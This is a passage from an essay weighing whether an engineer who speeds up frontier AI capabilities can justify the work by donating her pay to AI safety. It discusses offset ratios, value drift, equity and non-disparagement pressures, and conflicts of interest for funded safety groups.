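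A different LessWrong commenter guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought a ratio of 1 to 10 was also reasonable. Three safety researchers would then offset 300 capabilities researchers, or 30 at the lower ratio. This is about the most favorable numerical estimate anyone has offered for the plan, but it is a guess about typical researchers, and the engineer would be working at the frontier on an unusually harmful kind of problem.

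80,000 Hours' test for harmful jobs requires more than breaking even. For her donations to do 100 times as much good as her work does harm, the engineer would have to be able to cancel a year's harm for no more than $7,500, or 0.75 per cent of her pay. A multiple of 10 would raise that limit to $75,000, and the multiples of 2 to 5 for side effects would raise it to between $150,000 and $375,000. If the true cost were $100,000, her ratio would be 7.5 and she would pass only this last test. She might later fail that too, because her ratio would fall to 1.5 if new donors made each dollar a fifth as useful.

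Some commenters rejected offsetting altogether. One wrote that there is "no offsetting creating a world ender", and thought that for some harms the real price is far above anything people would pay in practice. Another asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. The commenter who had proposed the pledge replied that few people consider capabilities work comparable to murder, and pointed to carbon offsets and the taxes companies pay on pollution.

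The engineer's work would add a small amount to the risk of extinction, and her donations could in principle reduce that risk by more, although no donation could make up for extinction after it happened. The objection that extinction is irreversible has more force against relying on her estimates. If she has misjudged either amount, nobody will be able to correct the mistake afterwards, which is a reason to require that the estimated reduction be much larger than the estimated increase.

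Another objection is that people tend to fund the strategy they already believe in. One commenter argued that someone who joins an AI company to work on safety and then donates to AI safety is compounding any harm, because the job and the donations rest on the same beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, both fail. A similar criticism could apply to the engineer. Suppose she tolerates a little acceleration because she thinks technical research will make AI safe in time, and she funds that research. If it cannot succeed in time, her work does more harm than she expected and her donations do less good.

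She could hedge by funding people who want to slow AI down, since their work is most valuable if she is wrong. Her donations would then work against what she does in her job. One commenter proposes to "burn" surplus pay on a random ineffective charity. That would protect her judgement, but it would remove the benefit that is supposed to justify the job.

### Whether the harm is a means to the donation

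The multiples of 2 to 5 apply only if the harm is a side effect. The danger of a catastrophe seems to be one, because if someone found a way to make AI completely safe tomorrow, the engineer's employer would still want cheaper training and still pay her.

But her employer is paying for faster progress, which leaves less time for safety work. A polluting factory can fit filters and keep producing, whereas the engineer can't speed up progress without reducing that time. If the harm is the lost time, it is very close to being the means by which she earns her donations. It is probably fairest to say that she uses acceleration as a means and accepts the risk of catastrophe as its side effect. That is a weak basis for claiming the lowest multiples, especially when the people at risk have not consented.

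Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took a much harsher view in March 2023. Commenting on Eevee's post, he said that no career was as harmful as working directly on cutting-edge general AI. He called doing that work in order to donate "even more reprehensible than [Sam Bankman-Fried] stealing money from FTX customers" and donating it. Another commenter, Sanjay, thought this was a strong claim and found a word like "reprehensible" surprising, given that capabilities work might turn out to be beneficial.

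Habryka answered that causing human extinction is vastly worse than fraud, and that almost everyone he knew in the field now wished for more time. But one person's capabilities work adds only a small probability of extinction, so he thought the average capabilities researcher did less harm than Bankman-Fried, while someone who founded a company like OpenAI did substantially more. He thought both fraudsters and employees who work on capabilities for money deserved a strong response. However, he did not want most people to treat the two groups the same way, partly because the line against fraud is clearer.

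The qualification concedes a lot, and it is hard to reconcile with a high estimate of the risk. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which most people would consider worse than the losses at FTX. Anyone who thinks the average researcher is less harmful than Bankman-Fried has to believe that the added risk is smaller than one in a million, or give extra weight to harm that is certain and deliberate. The average shouldn't reassure the engineer much anyway, because a company offering her $1 million a year expects her to contribute more than most.

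## How pay and equity affect the employee and the groups they fund

Even if the engineer estimates that her donations would do far more good than her work does harm, the plan can fail because it depends on later decisions. She has to keep giving, choose good recipients, notice if the job becomes more harmful than she expected, and leave if it does. Her pay and her colleagues could affect her judgement each time.

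### Changing her mind about the risk

Value drift is a change in goals or beliefs that comes from a person's surroundings and incentives, not from arguments they would endorse. Expert 4 in 80,000 Hours' survey described how it might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to gain skills, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. Eventually they say the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them when they started. Expert 1 had noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to think, or come to think, that AI will be fairly easy to make safe. Expert 1 blamed much of this on conformity and motivated reasoning, which means believing something because one wants it to be true.

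Motivated reasoning doesn't require a large salary. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. An engineer who gives away most of her pay could likewise play down warnings so that she can keep doing work she loves.

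These are personal accounts, not experiments. Expert 1's observation points to a danger for the engineer only if working at the companies makes people more optimistic. Optimistic people may instead be more willing to work for them.

Recent events also suggest that employees can stay worried about AI risk. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed some of what he said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

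Employees may instead change their minds about how to respond to the danger. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The engineer could still believe that AI may kill everyone but come to accept almost any project, reasoning that someone else would do it and that her donations are helping.

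### The cost of leaving

Companies often use "golden handcuffs", pay that employees forfeit if they leave early. Suppose the engineer's pay includes $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she gives up $1.25 million, or $2.5 million if the share price has doubled by then.

Unvested shares are pay for work the employee has not done yet, so she should compare what she would donate from that work with the harm it would do. A donor may find the shares harder to give up than someone who planned to keep the money. Shares worth $1.25 million would pay five safety researchers $250,000 each for a year, so resigning could feel like taking the money from them. A higher share price gives her a reason to stay, since she could donate more, but it may also mean that the company is advancing faster, in which case her work may be doing more harm too.

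Coxon left Anthropic after four months, even though his first shares would have vested after six (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares.

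His case shows that people can leave before they are paid in full, but not that leaving is easy. Nobody can count those who stayed for the money, because few of them would say so, and perhaps few even know it. Shares can also cause stress after they vest. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that he was "sort of stressing" about vested shares he could not yet sell, which made up a huge part of his wealth.

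### Shares and silence

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest documented case of a company using equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the agreement banned departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. She wrote that those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (quoted in Willison, 2024). This equity was pay they had already earned, and was probably worth millions of dollars.

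OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In the same statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

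Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* says he risked losing about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

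Even without such a contract, an employee with shares loses money if her criticism lowers the share price. If she has promised the shares to charity, the charity loses too. It is hard to know how often this keeps people quiet. Hubinger criticised Anthropic while working there, saying it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Nolan also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Employees can speak about the general danger, then, but they may find it harder to reveal a particular failure that would hurt their company and not its rivals.

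### Using donations to excuse more harm

The donations could affect the engineer's judgement through moral licensing, in which doing something good makes a person feel entitled to do something worse. She might accept a more harmful project because she feels her donations already make up for the harm. People discussing whether AI employees could offset their harm raised this worry, but it is a conjecture about how such donors would behave. She can check herself for it when she changes projects. If she doesn't redo her estimate of the harm she does and the good her donations do, she is using the donations as an excuse. If the new project does twice as much harm as the old one, for example, her donations have to do twice as much good to keep the same ratio.

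### How strong is the influence?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks these pressures are overwhelming. In her EA Forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she told people who had joined frontier companies to do good that they were deluded and should quit. She argued that one person could not change a company of a thousand people with duties to investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She thought the real harm was that people stopped speaking out about the danger, some because they had signed agreements, some because they hoped the companies would hire them, and others because they deferred to friends who worked there.

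A commenter, Jason, generalized from her post that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others. He pointed out that almost everyone probably thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. A new engineer with thousands of colleagues is unlikely to influence them more than they influence the engineer.

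Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. Her view that people inevitably become corrupt didn't match his impression, and he argued that working at a frontier company can give people the expertise and standing to warn others. Elmore was mostly criticizing people who hope to change a company from inside. The engineer doesn't need to do that, but Elmore's warning still applies to her because she needs to keep judging her own work honestly.

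An Anthropic employee who holds shares gave a different reply in an online discussion. They had pledged half their shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They said they did not notice their shares affecting them when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They also thought that because other employees would give far larger sums to similar causes, they would have 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without shares. They considered friends, status and living in Berkeley or San Francisco much stronger influences.

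Someone answered that people are not aware of everything that affects their decisions. The employee agreed and said they were biased in many ways, but not much by their shares. That may be true, but if colleagues and status distort the engineer's judgement more than money does, giving away the money leaves the larger problem in place. The 99 per cent argument also means that anyone who expects to benefit from these donations, including people who have never worked at the company, has a reason to want it to do well.

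### Giving the money away, or burning it

Jay Bailey tried to limit money's influence on him before he had a job offer. He was considering Google DeepMind's safety team, and he suspected that most safety researchers who join such companies think the incentives will affect them less than they affect other people. So he promised himself and several people close to him that, if he joined a frontier company's safety team, he would donate everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would pay. He also invited people to ask him in public whether he was keeping the promise.

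Almost at once, he felt much less interested in the job. He already had enough money and lived well below his means, and he noticed the salary's effect on him only when he compared how he felt about the job with and without the extra money. He later thought he would very probably join Australia's new AI safety institute instead. This is one person's account, and a commenter suggested that he may simply have disliked the thought of handing over a large sum. Still, the test is easy and could reveal a motive that a person would otherwise miss.

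The engineer's plan already includes Bailey's promise, since she would keep $125,000 in either job and give away the rest. Making that promise binding before she accepts would show whether she still wants the job. But the good her donations might do is her main reason for taking the job, whereas Bailey was choosing a job for its safety work and found the good his donations might do too abstract to move him the way a large salary did.

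A LessWrong commenter proposed that employees give nearly all their pay above about $100,000 to an ineffective charity. The commenter thinks that employees who donate to organisations they believe in still have a motive to keep earning and do whatever the company asks. Giving the money to an ineffective charity would remove that motive as well as the selfish one, though status, friends or interesting work could still influence them.

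Burning equity could suit someone in a safety role, because their work would still be useful. The engineer relies on her donations to do good, so she has to accept the bias and have other people check her reasoning.

### Keeping the option to leave

Some protections preserve the benefit of the donations. Jason suggested living on much less than a company salary and saving most of the rest, keeping enough friends outside the company, and publicly committing to "yellow lines" and "red lines". The employee would seriously consider leaving if a yellow line were crossed, and would have to leave if a red line were crossed. Expert 4 also thought anyone in a capabilities role should keep socializing with people who worry about AI and keep reading new work on the risk.

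| Safeguard | What the engineer could do | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Publish the share of pay she will give each year and report what she gave | She keeps postponing gifts until the next shares vest |
| Outside savings | Keep two years' living costs, or $250,000, in assets unrelated to AI | Her spending rises with her pay, or nearly all her wealth is in company shares |
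| Outside friends | Regularly discuss her work with people who would be glad to see her quit | She avoids the subject, or dismisses every objection as naive |
| Exit conditions | Write down what would make her leave, and ask someone outside to judge whether it has happened | A condition comes true and she rewrites it |

The savings would delay some of her donations, but without them she might not be able to afford to leave. The pledge is probably the weakest of these protections, because it makes her more likely to give the money but does nothing to stop her accepting more harmful work. Exit conditions address that more directly. For example, she might decide to leave if the company released a model against the advice of its own safety staff, or if her yearly estimate of the harm rose above a fixed amount.

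Carlsmith prepared in some of these ways before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave or see his shares lose value, and to stay in touch with people who held different views. He also agreed in advance that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and said that losing the ability to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, because he might learn something. That is reasonable, though learning and value drift can feel the same from the inside, so an outsider should judge the exit conditions. These plans did not satisfy Elmore, who commented "Sellout" on his move, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

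### What the money does to safety groups

Some groups that receive AI safety donations assess the companies where the donors work. One writer on the EA Forum compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute would find it harder to say that a drug does not work. Similarly, a safety group that relied on money from Anthropic's employees might find it harder to conclude that Anthropic should be restrained.

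This can happen without anyone threatening the group. Donors with the same employer, friends and advisers will tend to support similar work. Groups whose findings fit with the company's plans may grow, while those that want the company to stop may struggle. The writer predicted that, if this worry was right, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than average. These forecasts are not evidence that it has already happened. Anthropic's employees disagree with each other, and some may fund its critics. Governments and other foundations are also giving more.

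If the engineer alone gave $750,000 a year to a safety group with a budget of $1.5 million, half the group's income would depend on her job. The group might hesitate to criticise her employer, and she might hesitate to resign because the group's staff could lose their jobs. Salaries at AI companies also push up what safety groups have to pay researchers, so each donation funds less work.

Groups that assess AI companies could refuse donations from those companies' employees, or limit them to perhaps a tenth of the group's income. They could also publish their funding sources and sell donated shares immediately, so that their budgets don't depend on the company's share price. The engineer could pay for several years of work at once, so the group could plan without relying on her to stay. She could also give through a fund whose managers choose the recipients. This would reduce her personal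 influence, but if most of the fund's money came from AI shares, the recipients would still have a stake in the industry's success.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Bengio called on people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and he accepted that they had real reasons for staying, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to release.

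The reasons Bengio accepts for staying apply mainly to people who use their position to make AI safer. An engineer who makes training cheaper and donates her salary does not need inside information to donate. Bengio also wrote that independent groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, lack "time, and people like you". Her job would leave them less time, and her donations would not replace her skills.

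Bengio has a stake in this because LawZero needs staff. LawZero is also unusually well funded, since Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. A small group that cannot pay its researchers might reasonably prefer the engineer's money to her application. Before assuming so, she could ask the groups she means to fund which they would prefer.
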